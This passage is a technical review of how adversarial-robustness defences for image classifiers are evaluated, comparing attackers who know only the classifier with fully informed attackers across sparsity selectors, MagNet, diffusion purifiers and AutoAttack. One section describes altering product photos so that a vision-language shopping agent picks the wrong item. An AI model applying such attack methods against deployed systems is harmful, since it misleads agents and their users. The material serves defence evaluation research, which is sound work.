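The study also included MagNet, the defence that cleans images with autoencoders. An attacker with full knowledge needed an average change of 0.29 to fool a MagNet system on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.17 for a standard network, so some of MagNet's protection did not depend on secrecy. In the translucent-box test, MagNet often withstood attacks built against substitutes with other defences but was vulnerable to attacks built against substitutes with MagNet. The attacker lacked the real system's weights in both cases, so knowing that the target used MagNet seems to have made the difference. Ge and colleagues show these results only as shades of grey, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge.

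For a system with a selector, the different tests assume the following:

| Attacker | Knowledge of the selector | Knowledge of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-only | none | complete |
| Limited-knowledge, as in the spam and PDF tests | the selected features | enough to train a substitute |
| Translucent-box | design and training process | design and training process |
| Full-knowledge | complete | complete |

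### The costs of testing at several levels

If an attacker can know each of four parts fully, partly or not at all, there are $3^4 = 81$ possible combinations, and treating the selector as a fifth part raises this to 243. Most are not worth testing. As with Carlini and Wagner's three attackers, intermediate tests are useful mainly when the two extremes give different results, and then only for secrets that the operator has some chance of keeping.

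A team that runs many tests may also run each one badly. The multi-substitute attack required 15 trained networks for every target, and a team that has to cover six levels may settle for one substitute at each. A single attack also doesn't represent every attack possible at its level. PDFrate's developers had proposed adding examples of an expected attack to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked against that exact attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% when the attack was different.

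The gains from hiding different components cannot be added together. Suppose hiding the selector raises robust accuracy by 20 points above the full-knowledge score, and hiding the classifier raises it by 30. Hiding both could raise it by more than 50 points if each secret makes the other harder to guess. The gain could also be only 30 points if an attacker without the classifier's weights has to use a general attack that knowing the selector would not improve.

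A more serious objection is that a paper with several scores can put the most flattering one in its abstract. None of these frameworks prevents that, and inconsistent labels make it harder to notice. "Limited knowledge" can mean that the attacker doesn't know the classifier, the selector or only the trained weights. Authors could reduce the problem by always printing the full-knowledge score beside any higher one and stating which information, withheld from the attacker, accounts for the difference.

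For a two-stage system whose classifier is public, three scores would cover most of what an operator needs: one for an attacker unaware of the selector, one for an attacker who knows how the developers trained it, and one for an attacker with a copy of it. The login study reports the first and a version of the third. It does not include a test in which the attacker trains a substitute selector. Such a test would show whether keeping the real selector's weights private offers any protection.

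## How much measured robustness comes from the attacker's ignorance

A stage in front of a classifier may weaken every attack, or only attacks by people who don't know about it. The gap between the scores under classifier-only and full-knowledge attacks is meant to measure the second effect. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues calculated what each attacker can achieve against one simple kind of system. Their formulas show what the gap depends on, which helps in interpreting the measurements on neural networks.

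### A linear classifier behind a selector

A linear classifier computes a score $w^{\top}x$, a weighted sum of the $N$ features in $x$, and compares it with a threshold. The attacker adds a change $e$ to $x$ that moves each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. The damage $\Delta$ is how far $e$ moves the score.

Marzi and colleagues' selector works on patterns rather than individual pixels. It treats an image as a weighted sum of $N$ patterns $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_N$, which form an orthonormal basis (each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others). The coefficient $\psi_k^{\top}x$ measures how much of pattern $k$ the image contains. The selector keeps the $K$ coefficients with the largest absolute values, sets the others to zero and rebuilds the image. The theory assumes that $K$ patterns are enough to reproduce an unattacked image exactly, which is only approximately true of real images.

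Without a selector, the attacker does best by moving every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives

$$\Delta_0 = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

Now add the selector, and suppose that the attack doesn't change which patterns it keeps. Only the part of $e$ made up of kept patterns reaches the classifier. If $S$ is the set of kept patterns, that part is

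$$P(e) = \sum_{k\in S}\psi_k\,(\psi_k^{\top}e).$$

The score changes by $w^{\top}P(e)$, which equals $e^{\top}P(w)$ because $P$ is an orthogonal projection. The defended system therefore responds to the attack as if its weights were $P(w)$ instead of $w$.

The classifier-only attacker knows $w$ and still submits $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$. The full-knowledge attacker can calculate $P(w)$ and submits $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(P(w))$. Their damages are

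$$\Delta_{\text{classifier-only}} = \varepsilon\,\big|\mathrm{sgn}(w)^{\top}P(w)\big| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_{\text{full}} = \varepsilon\,\lVert P(w)\rVert_1.$$

The two attackers move the features by the same amount and differ only in direction. An attacker who doesn't know the selector is less effective when a feature's weight has opposite signs in $w$ and $P(w)$, because the attacker then pushes that feature the wrong way.

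These formulas need the kept set to stay fixed, and Marzi and colleagues give a condition that guarantees it. An attack can change the coefficient of pattern $k$ by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\psi_k\rVert_1$. Let $M$ be the largest value of $\lVert\psi_k\rVert_1$ over all patterns, and let $\lambda$ be the smallest absolute value among the kept coefficients. After the attack, every kept coefficient is still at least $\lambda-\varepsilon M$. The dropped coefficients started at zero, so none is above $\varepsilon M$. The two groups cannot swap members if

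$$\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon} > 2M.$$

With a larger budget, the attacker may be able to make the selector keep different patterns, and the two formulas may no longer apply.

### How the damage grows

To see how much the selector helps in general, Marzi and colleagues average over classifiers with random weights. The weights are independent, with mean and median zero and average absolute value $\mu$. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018), a longer paper by the same group, proves that without a selector the damage per feature, $\Delta_0/N$, approaches $\varepsilon\mu$ as $N$ grows. The total damage is therefore roughly proportional to the number of features, which is why tiny changes to many pixels can have a large combined effect.

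The first theorem about the selector covers the classifier-only attacker. As $K$ grows, $\Delta_{\text{classifier-only}}/K$ approaches the same value, $\varepsilon\mu$. The selector therefore reduces this attacker's damage to about $K/N$ of what it would be without the selector. If the selector keeps 2% of the patterns, about 2% of the damage remains.

The second theorem covers the full-knowledge attacker. With probability approaching 1 as $N$ grows,

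$$\Delta_{\text{full}} \le O\big(K\,\mathrm{polylog}(N)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{polylog}(N)$ stands for some power of the logarithm of $N$. The theorem requires the weights to be bounded and the patterns to be localised, in the sense that $\lVert\psi_k\rVert_1$ grows no faster than $\log N$. In this model, then, hiding the selector reduces the damage by at most a polylogarithmic factor, and the rest of the reduction comes from discarding patterns.

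The factor is easy to estimate when the weights are normally distributed and no two kept patterns share a pixel. On average, each kept pattern contributes $\varepsilon\mu$ to the classifier-only damage and $\varepsilon\mu\lVert\psi_k\rVert_1$ to the full-knowledge damage, so the ratio of full-knowledge to classifier-only damage is the average of $\lVert\psi_k\rVert_1$. If each pattern is a single pixel, the ratio is 1 and knowing the selector gives the attacker no advantage. If each pattern is spread evenly over 16 pixels, its entries are $\pm\tfrac14$, and an attacker who knows the selector does four times as much damage. This fits Marzi and colleagues' advice to use localised patterns, such as wavelets, which are short ripples confined to part of the image.

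In a trained classifier, neighbouring pixels tend to have related weights, so the weights are not independent random numbers. The theorems describe how the damage scales on average over many hypothetical classifiers, and a particular classifier may behave quite differently.

### Geometry and budget

In one example, $w=(3,-1)$ and the selector keeps only the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, so it replaces both features with their average. Projecting the weights gives $P(w)=(1,1)$. Without a selector, the damage is $4\varepsilon$. With the selector, the classifier-only attacker raises the first feature by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the second by $\varepsilon$, which leaves the average unchanged and does no damage. The full-knowledge attacker raises both by $\varepsilon$ and does damage of $2\varepsilon$. The classifier-only test would therefore show perfect protection, although half of the undefended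 damage is still possible.

For the input $(5,5)$, the kept coefficient is $5\sqrt2$ and $M=\sqrt2$, so the condition on the kept set guarantees that the set stays fixed for any $\varepsilon$ below 2.5. The set actually stays fixed for any $\varepsilon$ below 5, because no attack can shrink the kept coefficient and enlarge the dropped one by the full amount at the same time.

In the second example, $w=(4,3,2,1)$ and a fixed mask keeps only features 3 and 4. The table gives the damage under three kinds of budget.

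| What the attacker may change | No selector | Selector unknown | Selector known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature, by up to $\varepsilon$ | $10\varepsilon$ | $3\varepsilon$ | $3\varepsilon$ |
| Any features, total Euclidean length 1 | 5.48 | 0.91 | 2.24 |
| One feature, by 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

If the attacker may shift every feature, the selector removes 70% of the damage, and hiding the selector doesn't reduce the damage further. The attacker doesn't have to choose between features, so changing the dropped ones takes no budget from the others. If the Euclidean length of the change is limited, the uninformed attacker spends most of the budget on features 1 and 2, which have the largest weights but never reach the classifier. If only one feature may change, the uninformed attacker picks feature 1, which has no effect.

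The gap therefore depends on the budget and on the geometry of the selection, even for a linear classifier. A mask on individual features can produce a large gap under a one-feature budget and none under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, whereas a selector that mixes features can produce a gap under both. The login test let the attacker change one movement out of ten, which gives an uninformed attacker the most opportunity to change the wrong one.

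An attack that damages a linear classifier's score causes a mistake only if it moves the score past the threshold. The gap in robust accuracy is therefore the share of inputs whose distance from the threshold lies between the damage done by the weaker attack and the damage done by the stronger one. The gap is zero if the budget $\varepsilon$ is so small that neither attack ever works, or so large that both always work. A small gap at one value of $\varepsilon$ is therefore weak evidence of a small gap at another.

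### Threes and sevens

Marzi and colleagues tested their selector on MNIST, using a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and the attacker could change each by 0.25, an eighth of the full range. The selector kept 2% of the wavelet coefficients, and they retrained the classifier on images that had passed through the selector.

| | No selector | Selector |
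|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Classifier-only attack | 0% | 97.31% |
| Full-knowledge attack | 0% | 94.62% |

The gap is 2.69 percentage points, and nearly all of the protection remains when the attacker knows the selector. This agrees with the theory, which predicts a large reduction from discarding patterns and a smaller effect from secrecy when the patterns are localised. The task is also one of the easiest in common use, with only two classes that differ clearly in shape, so most images may be far enough from the threshold to withstand either attack.

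When the selector kept a larger share of the coefficients, accuracy under both attacks fell. The full-knowledge attack then became less effective than the classifier-only one. Better knowledge can't make the best attack worse, and Marzi and colleagues identify the reason: the attack changed which patterns the selector kept, so it had been aimed at the wrong ones. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues improved it by recalculating the kept set after each step,

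$$e^{[i+1]} = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(P\big(w,\;x+e^{[i]}\big)\Big),$$

where $P(w,\,x+e^{[i]})$ projects the weights onto the patterns that the selector keeps for the altered image.

The same reasoning applies approximately to neural networks. Many networks consist of weighted sums and simple switches, such as units that output zero when their input is negative, so the output is a linear function of the input as long as no switch flips. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, used this to attack a four-layer network that recognised all ten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on pixels ranging from 0 to 1. Without a selector, the attack cut accuracy from 99.38% to 8.87%. With a selector that kept 3% of the coefficients, accuracy was 88.76% against the classifier-only attacker and 84.04% against the full-knowledge attacker.

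The 4.72-point gap is probably an underestimate. In the longer paper, the same group attacked a similar network with PGD from 100 random starting points, and accuracy fell to 61.04% even though the budget was only 0.2. That system's selector used a different wavelet and kept 3.5% of the coefficients, but those differences seem unlikely to account for 23 points. The selector still helped considerably, since the undefended network scored 5.12% under the same kind of attack. The longer paper has no classifier-only score to compare with the 61.04%, so the size of the gap under the stronger attack is unknown.

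### A shopping agent

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests image-cleaning defences for an agent that people might plausibly deploy. The agent looks at a web page, reads which product the user wants and picks it from five product photos. It runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with public weights. Anyone who supplies a photo to the shop can download the model and practise attacks on it, but may not know how the operator cleans the page first. The classifier-only test is meant for this situation.

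The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product so that the agent picks it. Each pixel may change by up to 64 steps on the 256-level brightness scale. Changes that large are easy to see, but two annotators still classified the products in the altered photos at least as accurately as those in clean ones.

For the classifier-only test, Lin and colleagues used the undefended agent to prepare eight altered versions of each page, and scored each defence on the version that harmed it most. The full-knowledge attack starts from one of these versions and runs 60 more steps through the defence. Its score is the worst result for the defence among the new versions and the starting one, so the extra knowledge should not make the attack look weaker, apart from random variation.

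The simplest defences in the test are JPEG compression at quality 60 and GN-16, which adds random noise. The others are diffusion purifiers, which add noise to the page and then remove it with an image-generating network to try to remove the attacker's changes too. DC-4 adds noise at a level of 0.4 to the 15% of the page that most strongly activates the agent's vision network, and 0.2 elsewhere. DC-4+ raises the level elsewhere to 0.3. G@0.2 uses 0.2 everywhere. SSNI estimates a suitable level from each input, and DiffCAP adds noise until the image meets a stopping rule.

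The table shows the percentage of pages on which the agent still picked the right product, with 95% intervals in brackets. The gaps are calculated from the scores.

| Defence | Classifier-only | Full-knowledge | Gap | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG-60 | 40.0 (28.3–51.7) | 8.3 (1.7–16.7) | 31.7 | 60 |
| GN-16 | 39.6 (28.3–51.3) | 12.1 (5.0–20.0) | 27.5 | 60 |
| G@0.2 | 85.0 (75.0–93.3) | 50.8 (38.3–63.3) | 34.2 | 60 |
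| DC-4 | 87.5 (79.2–94.2) | 57.5 (45.0–70.0) | 30.0 | 60 |
| DC-4+ | 89.2 (81.7–95.8) | 80.8 (70.8–90.0) | 8.4 | 60 |
| SSNI | 45.0 (25.0–65.0) | 30.0 (10.0–50.0) | 15.0 | 20 |
| DiffCAP | 25.0 (10.0–45.0) | 10.0 (0.0–25.0) | 15.0 | 20 |

JPEG-60 and DC-4 lost almost the same number of points, but the loss was about four fifths of JPEG-60's score and only a third of DC-4's. DC-4+ lost 8.4 points, or about five pages out of 60. The results for SSNI and DiffCAP are very uncertain because each 15-point gap is only three pages.

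The three strongest defences, G@0.2, DC-4 and DC-4+, score within about four points of one another in the classifier-only test. An operator who ran only that test would have little reason to prefer DC-4+, particularly because it reduces accuracy on unattacked pages by 5.3 points, compared with 3.0 for DC-4. Against the full-knowledge attacker, DC-4+ leads DC-4 by 23 points and G@0.2 by 30. DC-4+ differs from DC-4 only by adding more noise to most of the page, so the extra noise seems to provide protection that doesn't depend on secrecy. Some of DC-4+'s advantage could still disappear under a stronger attack, since the full-knowledge scores are upper bounds.

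Some of the fall in accuracy under the full-knowledge attacker may be due to extra computation rather than knowledge of the defence. The classifier-only alterations took 60 to 100 optimisation steps each, and the full-knowledge attacker added 60 more to one of them. To isolate the value of knowing the defence, a tester could give the classifier-only attacker the same extra steps against the undefended agent.

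#### Choosing where to clean

DC-4 resembles an input-dependent selector in that it examines each page to decide which part needs the most cleaning, but this choice contributed little. When Lin and colleagues removed the mask and treated the whole page alike, the classifier-only score fell from 87.5 to 84.2, a difference of 3.3 points (interval −1.7 to 9.2). On 273 new pages the difference was 1.6 points (interval −0.7 to 4.0). On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the scores with and without the mask were identical.

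SSNI, which estimates the amount of noise to use from the input, scored 56.7 on the full set of 60 pages, while a fixed level with the same accuracy on clean pages scored 75.0. The attacker had used smooth changes in brightness, which SSNI's estimator hardly distinguished from ordinary content. An attacker could therefore mislead the estimator without knowing anything about SSNI, so hiding how a defence adjusts to its input doesn't guarantee that it will adjust well.

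#### Guessing the preprocessor

An attacker who doesn't know the exact defence may still guess how an image will be processed. Websites often shrink and compress uploaded photos. Lin and colleagues simulated this by halving the photo's width and height, compressing it with JPEG at quality 75 and enlarging it again. Smooth alterations made without accounting for this processing fooled the undefended agent on 41 of 60 pages before the photo was processed, but on only two afterwards. Other alterations, optimised to survive random amounts of compression, resizing, noise and blur, fooled the agent on 37 pages before processing and 31 afterwards.

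The two sets of alterations also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge. It suggests that a rough idea of the preprocessor can be nearly as useful as its exact settings, though here those settings were within the range the attacker had prepared for.

A separate experiment varied that range. The agent answered questions about text in photographs, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 steps, and the defence was JPEG compression at quality 20. The agent kept 66.9% accuracy when the attacker had prepared for qualities between 60 and 95. Adding one alteration prepared for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered accuracy to 57.1%. At quality 50, close to the original range, the same addition changed accuracy by only 0.8 points. All of these attackers counted as unaware of the defence, so a classifier-only score also depends on what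 the tester lets the attacker guess.

Lin and colleagues report a similar result from PRAC, an earlier study of attacks on shopping agents. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, and an attacker who optimised through the compression raised it to 53.3%, recovering 44% of the loss. In Lin and colleagues' own test, PRAC's JPEG and blur defences kept at least 95% accuracy against PRAC's attack, which had a budget of 8 steps per pixel. The same defences kept at most 31.7% accuracy against the alterations prepared for web processing, which had a budget of 64 steps per pixel.

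### A ranking that reverses

The choice of attacker can also change which version of a defence looks best. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) cleans images by moving them towards more typical ones. It adds a little noise to an image, removes it with a network trained to do so, and measures how far the result is from the image before the noise was added. This reconstruction error tends to be smaller for ordinary images than for altered ones. The method searches near the incoming image for one with a low average error, favouring images whose error stays low under small changes in any direction.

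Hoang and colleagues tested three search radii on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The search radius is the greatest Euclidean distance that the purifier may move an image. The classifier-only attacker used 20 steps of PGD. The full-knowledge attacker used 20 steps with BPDA and also knew the noise samples, which the researchers had fixed in advance.

| Search radius | No attack | Classifier-only | Full-knowledge | Gap |
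|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% | 39.71 |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% | 23.38 |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% | 15.09 |

A developer relying on the classifier-only test would choose the smallest radius, which does worst against the full-knowledge attacker by almost 21 points. The classifier-only attack left each version's accuracy only 1.5 to 3.3 points below its accuracy on ordinary images, so the test's ranking mostly reflects how well each version classifies unattacked images.

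A plausible reason for the reversal is that a purifier with a larger radius can move further from the attacker's image, so its output may depend less on its exact starting point. It can also erase more genuine detail, which would explain the lower accuracy on ordinary images. All three versions used the same classifier, which was trained partly on images purified with a radius of 3, and this may also have favoured the largest radius.

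Hoang and colleagues gave the attacker the noise samples because their purifier uses the same ones every time. For purifiers that draw fresh noise, knowledge of the draw can account for a large part of the measured gap. Hoang and colleagues quote earlier tests of four diffusion purifiers, all more than 85% accurate on ordinary images, in which an attacker who knew the random draws reduced accuracy to between 4.98% and 39.16%. Those figures understate the robustness of a deployed purifier whose draws nobody can predict, so expectation over transformation is the fairer test for such a purifier.

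### When the front stage lowers robustness

In the measurements so far, defended systems have done better than undefended ones even against a fully informed attacker, or at least may have done, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose a linear classifier has weights $w=(3,0,0)$ and the selector keeps only the direction $(2,1,1)/\sqrt6$, so the projected weights are $P(w)=(2,1,1)$. Without the selector, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can change the score by $3\varepsilon$. With it, an attacker who doesn't know about the selector can change the score by $2\varepsilon$, and one who does can change it by $4\varepsilon$. The classifier ignores features 2 and 3, but the selector mixes them into feature 1, so the informed attacker can use all three. A test in which the attacker sees only the classifier would show the selector reducing the damage by a third, although it increases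 the worst-case damage by a third.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, found the same problem in neural networks and called it the robustness degradation effect. They took classifiers that adversarial training had already made fairly robust and put one of three existing image-cleaning networks in front of each. The designers had trained these cleaning networks on attacks against the classifier alone.

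One of the classifiers had gone through standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew both the classifier and its feature selector, and used PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Stage in front of the classifier | No attack | Full-knowledge attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38% | 43.29% |
| APE-G | 82.54% | 27.35% |
| NRP | 82.43% | 13.71% |
| HGD | 82.64% | 7.86% |
| Jointly trained preprocessor | 83.65% | 41.65% |

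All three existing preprocessors left accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged but made the system much easier to attack. Putting HGD in front of the classifier removed more than four fifths of its robustness. The same ordering appeared with two other adversarially trained classifiers, so the problem was not specific to one set of weights.

One of the two causes Zhou and colleagues suggest is that the preprocessors' training examples were fixed in advance. These examples targeted only the classifier, which did not change during training, so the preprocessors were never trained on attacks that took them into account. Retraining APE-G and HGD on attacks against the complete system made them more robust, but still less robust than the classifier alone.

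An attacker can also exploit weaknesses in the cleaning network, which is itself a neural network. In one comparison, the attacked images differed from the originals by an average of 7.51, measured as the sum of the pixel differences. Cleaning increased the average to 18.68, about two and a half times as much.

Their remedy, joint adversarial training, repeatedly attacks the complete system and updates the preprocessor so that its output stays close to the original image and the classifier gives the right answer. The classifier's weights stay fixed. This recovered most of the lost robustness, but the jointly trained preprocessor still scored 1.64 points below using no preprocessor. A variant also updated the classifier during training, then moved only the preprocessor to other classifiers. Against a fully informed attacker, it reached 43.89% on the classifier in the table, only 0.6 points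 above using no preprocessor.

A different design appeared to do better. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ME-Net*, randomly drop pixels and then reconstruct the whole image from its large-scale structure, which usually survives when some pixels are missing. They compared their preprocessor with three others on CIFAR-10, using classifiers without adversarial training and attackers who knew the defence. For thermometer encoding and PixelDefend, they reused Athalye and colleagues' figures:

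| Preprocessor | Attack steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 40 | 0.0% |
| Total variation minimisation | 100 | 0.4% |
| PixelDefend | 100 | 9.0% |
| ME-Net | 1,000 | 40.8% |

Yang and colleagues also report about 91% accuracy for ME-Net under a "black-box" attack. The difference between this and 40.8% doesn't measure the value of hiding the preprocessor, because the black-box attacker also lacked the real classifier's weights and worked from a separately trained copy of the network. One of their tables makes the difference look smaller by listing black-box scores of around 91% beside white-box scores of around 52%, but those white-box figures match the adversarially trained version of ME-Net and the black-box figures match the ordinary version.

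Combining ME-Net with adversarial training gave 52.8% accuracy against the full-knowledge attack, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding again weakened adversarial training, lowering accuracy on a larger network from 46.8% to 12.3%. ME-Net was trained on attacks that passed through its preprocessor, as Zhou and colleagues later recommended, but the thermometer defence had also been trained against attacks designed for its encoding.

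Tramèr and colleagues chose ME-Net as a case study because attacks had broken similar defences that used random preprocessing, yet Yang and colleagues had tested theirs thoroughly and concluded that it was sound. Tramèr and colleagues then substantially reduced the reported accuracy of 13 defences, including ME-Net. The apparent gain of 7.8 points from adding the preprocessor is therefore weak evidence that it improved robustness against the best available attack.

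## Whether a full-knowledge test can be trusted

Yang and colleagues gave their attacker complete knowledge of ME-Net and ran 1,000 attack steps, yet they still overestimated its robustness. An attacker who knows every weight can still use them badly, for example by following a gradient corrupted by a software bug. If an attacker who sees the classifier and its feature selector does little better than one who sees the classifier alone, the defence may not depend on secrecy, or the informed attack may just have been poor.

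Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences, almost all of which had, like ME-Net, come with adaptive tests. No single strategy would have broken all 13, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A paper's statement that it used an adaptive attack is therefore little evidence of how good the attack was.

### Three warning signs

A tester can rarely prove that an attack is the best possible, but some results show that it isn't. More knowledge cannot hurt an attacker, who can always use the same attack as someone who knows less. So if a full-knowledge attack does worse than one that uses only knowledge of the classifier, the full-knowledge attack is not the best possible.

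One sign that a full-knowledge test can't be trusted is that a less informed attack does better than the full-knowledge attack, as happened in 11 of the login study's 72 combinations of user and selector size.

The same reasoning applies to budgets. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. If measured accuracy rises, the attack is faulty. If it stays almost level over a wide range of budgets, the result is possible but suspicious, because the attacker is getting little or no benefit from having more images to choose from.

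With an unlimited budget, accuracy should reach zero, because the attacker can replace the input with any image that the system puts in another class. For the login system, an attacker who can replace all ten movements could replay a recording of the owner, which the system should accept about as often as it accepts the owner. Qin and colleagues used only a one-movement budget, so their results can't be checked for either of the signs that involve budgets.

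### Where AutoAttack fails

AutoAttack is a widely used package that runs several attacks without requiring the tester to choose settings. Most of the attacks use gradients, but one, Square, uses random search and needs only the system's outputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy against AutoAttack.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a system on which AutoAttack gives badly wrong results. They put a small denoising network in front of a classifier, kept the classifier's weights fixed, and gave the front network at most one pass of very gentle adversarial training. The front network is fully differentiable and has a shortcut from input to output, which normally helps gradients flow.

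The test used 500 CIFAR-10 images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. One system with a front network classified 91% of unaltered images correctly, 88% under PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Square, which uses no information about the system's internals, cut accuracy to 1%, and a version of BPDA that skipped the front network cut it to 0%. The front network had hidden the useful gradients and added no real protection. Square's advantage over the gradient attacks was one warning sign of this. The other two were that accuracy fell unusually slowly as the budget grew, and that it did not reach zero even when the attacker could change every pixel by the full brightness range.

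The failure was worse for an ensemble of three systems built on classifiers with some adversarial training. The ensemble chose one system at random for each query. Its accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack, almost 20 points above the best RobustBench result in the paper. An attack that ignored the front networks and used only the classifiers reduced accuracy to 18.2%. If AutoAttack counts as the full-knowledge test, the measured gap is minus 72.6 points.

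Randomness alone doesn't explain this, because AutoAttack worked well on random ensembles of three different classifiers without front networks. It reduced the accuracy of the most weakly trained ensemble to 29%, about the average for its three members under PGD.

### DiffPure

The longest-running dispute over a full-knowledge score concerns DiffPure, a diffusion purifier that Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced. It first mixes the incoming image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

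$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

An image-generating network, called a diffusion model, then removes the noise step by step. A smaller $\alpha$ obscures more of the attacker's change but also more of the picture. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never increases a standard statistical distance between the distributions of clean and attacked images. The theorem covers only the noising stage, and an attacker may be able to steer the denoiser, which is a neural network.

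Removing the noise takes about 100 steps on CIFAR-10. An ordinary gradient calculation stores the intermediate results of every step, which required more memory than was practical. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation and uses the same amount of memory regardless of the number of steps.

At an attack budget of 8/255, DiffPure kept 89.58% accuracy against attacks on the classifier alone and 70.64% against a full-knowledge attack, AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. The full-knowledge score was 5.4 points above that of the best network of the same kind adversarially trained without extra data.

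Nie and colleagues also checked their attack. They averaged gradients over 20 noise draws, after finding that five were enough for this budget, and tested the adjoint method on a simple example with a known answer. Square, the less informed attack, left accuracy at 85.42%, so it did worse than the full-knowledge attack, as expected. They took this as direct evidence of "insensitivity to gradient masking". Boytsov and colleagues' results suggest that the comparison with Square was a weak check, because Square performs poorly against random systems. It left an undefended random ensemble at 76% accuracy, while PGD cut the same ensemble to 2%.

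#### Better gradients

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the adjoint method with an ordinary gradient calculation, which fits in memory because their attack removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They then tested the altered image on the real purifier. PGD with 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% for the same attack using adjoint gradients.

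The attack algorithm also mattered, since AutoAttack still left accuracy at 63.60% even with the better gradients. If DiffPure's score against the classifier-only attack stayed at 89.58%, the gap between that score and its full-knowledge score grew from 19 points to 43 without any change to the defence. DiffPure's accuracy also fell well below that of the best adversarially trained networks.

Lee and Kim found that a weak full-knowledge attack can hide large differences between versions of a defence. GDMP is a purifier that steers its output towards the incoming image as it removes noise, to preserve detail. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

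| How GDMP measures similarity to the input | No attack | BPDA | PGD with better gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Pixel differences | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under BPDA the three versions look equally robust, so a developer would choose the last one for its accuracy on ordinary images. But that version is the least robust under the stronger attack, probably because steering the output towards the input also restores the attacker's change.

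Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust. Lee and Kim's test reversed this conclusion too, though with a different classifier. Adding a diffusion purifier lowered its robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%, and to 52.97% with more noise.

#### Errors in the attack software

Later attacks computed gradients through every step of the purifier by storing only the image at each step and recalculating the rest when needed. *ADBM* (2024) used full gradients to reduce DiffPure's score to 45.83%, compared with 51.13% for Lee and Kim's method on the same type of network. But Kassis, Hengartner and Yu say in *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025) that some of the software was faulty.

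One fault came from rounding. A common library stored the time of each denoising step in a slightly different format from the code that recalculated the step, and the differences built up. Kassis and colleagues measured the effect on one image at DiffPure's usual settings and found that the error was as large as the gradient.

Another fault affected purifiers like GDMP, where the input influences the output both directly and through the steering. By default, standard software leaves the steering path out of the gradient. This matters most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only for steering, so the omission left the attacker with almost no useful gradient. MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. With the missing path restored, it was 25.78% by majority vote over 128 noise draws, and only 2.73% of images withstood the attack in all 128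 draws.

### One draw or many

The scoring rule for a random purifier can change the result as much as the attack does. Suppose an altered image fools the system in 20% of noise draws. A test with one draw counts the image as safe 80% of the time. If the attacker can submit the image ten times and needs one success, the image counts as safe only $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, of the time. If the system purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, the system gives the right answer at least 97% of the time.

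Kassis and colleagues argue that a single draw is too noisy to measure robustness and doesn't account for attackers who try again. On 256 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, their standard attack left 17.19% of images correctly classified in all ten draws and 39.45% by majority vote. Earlier attack software had left 36.91% correctly classified in all ten draws, but it also used a different attack algorithm.

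When they corrected the gradients of an earlier attack, DiffHammer, only 10.16% of images survived it, which is lower than the 17.19% figure. They attribute differences of this size to random variation, but this one is 18 images out of 256, which seems rather large for chance. A tester should judge a defence by the most successful attack, so about 10% is the better estimate of how many images survive ten tries.

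Much of the difference between Lee and Kim's 46.84% and DiffBreak's 17.19% comes from the scoring rule. With one draw and only ten attack steps, DiffBreak's corrected gradients gave 48.05%, close to Lee and Kim's result.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, also calculated exact gradients, again by storing each step's image and recalculating the rest. This took 18 minutes per image on their hardware, compared with 23 for the adjoint method and 4 for Lee and Kim's shortcut.

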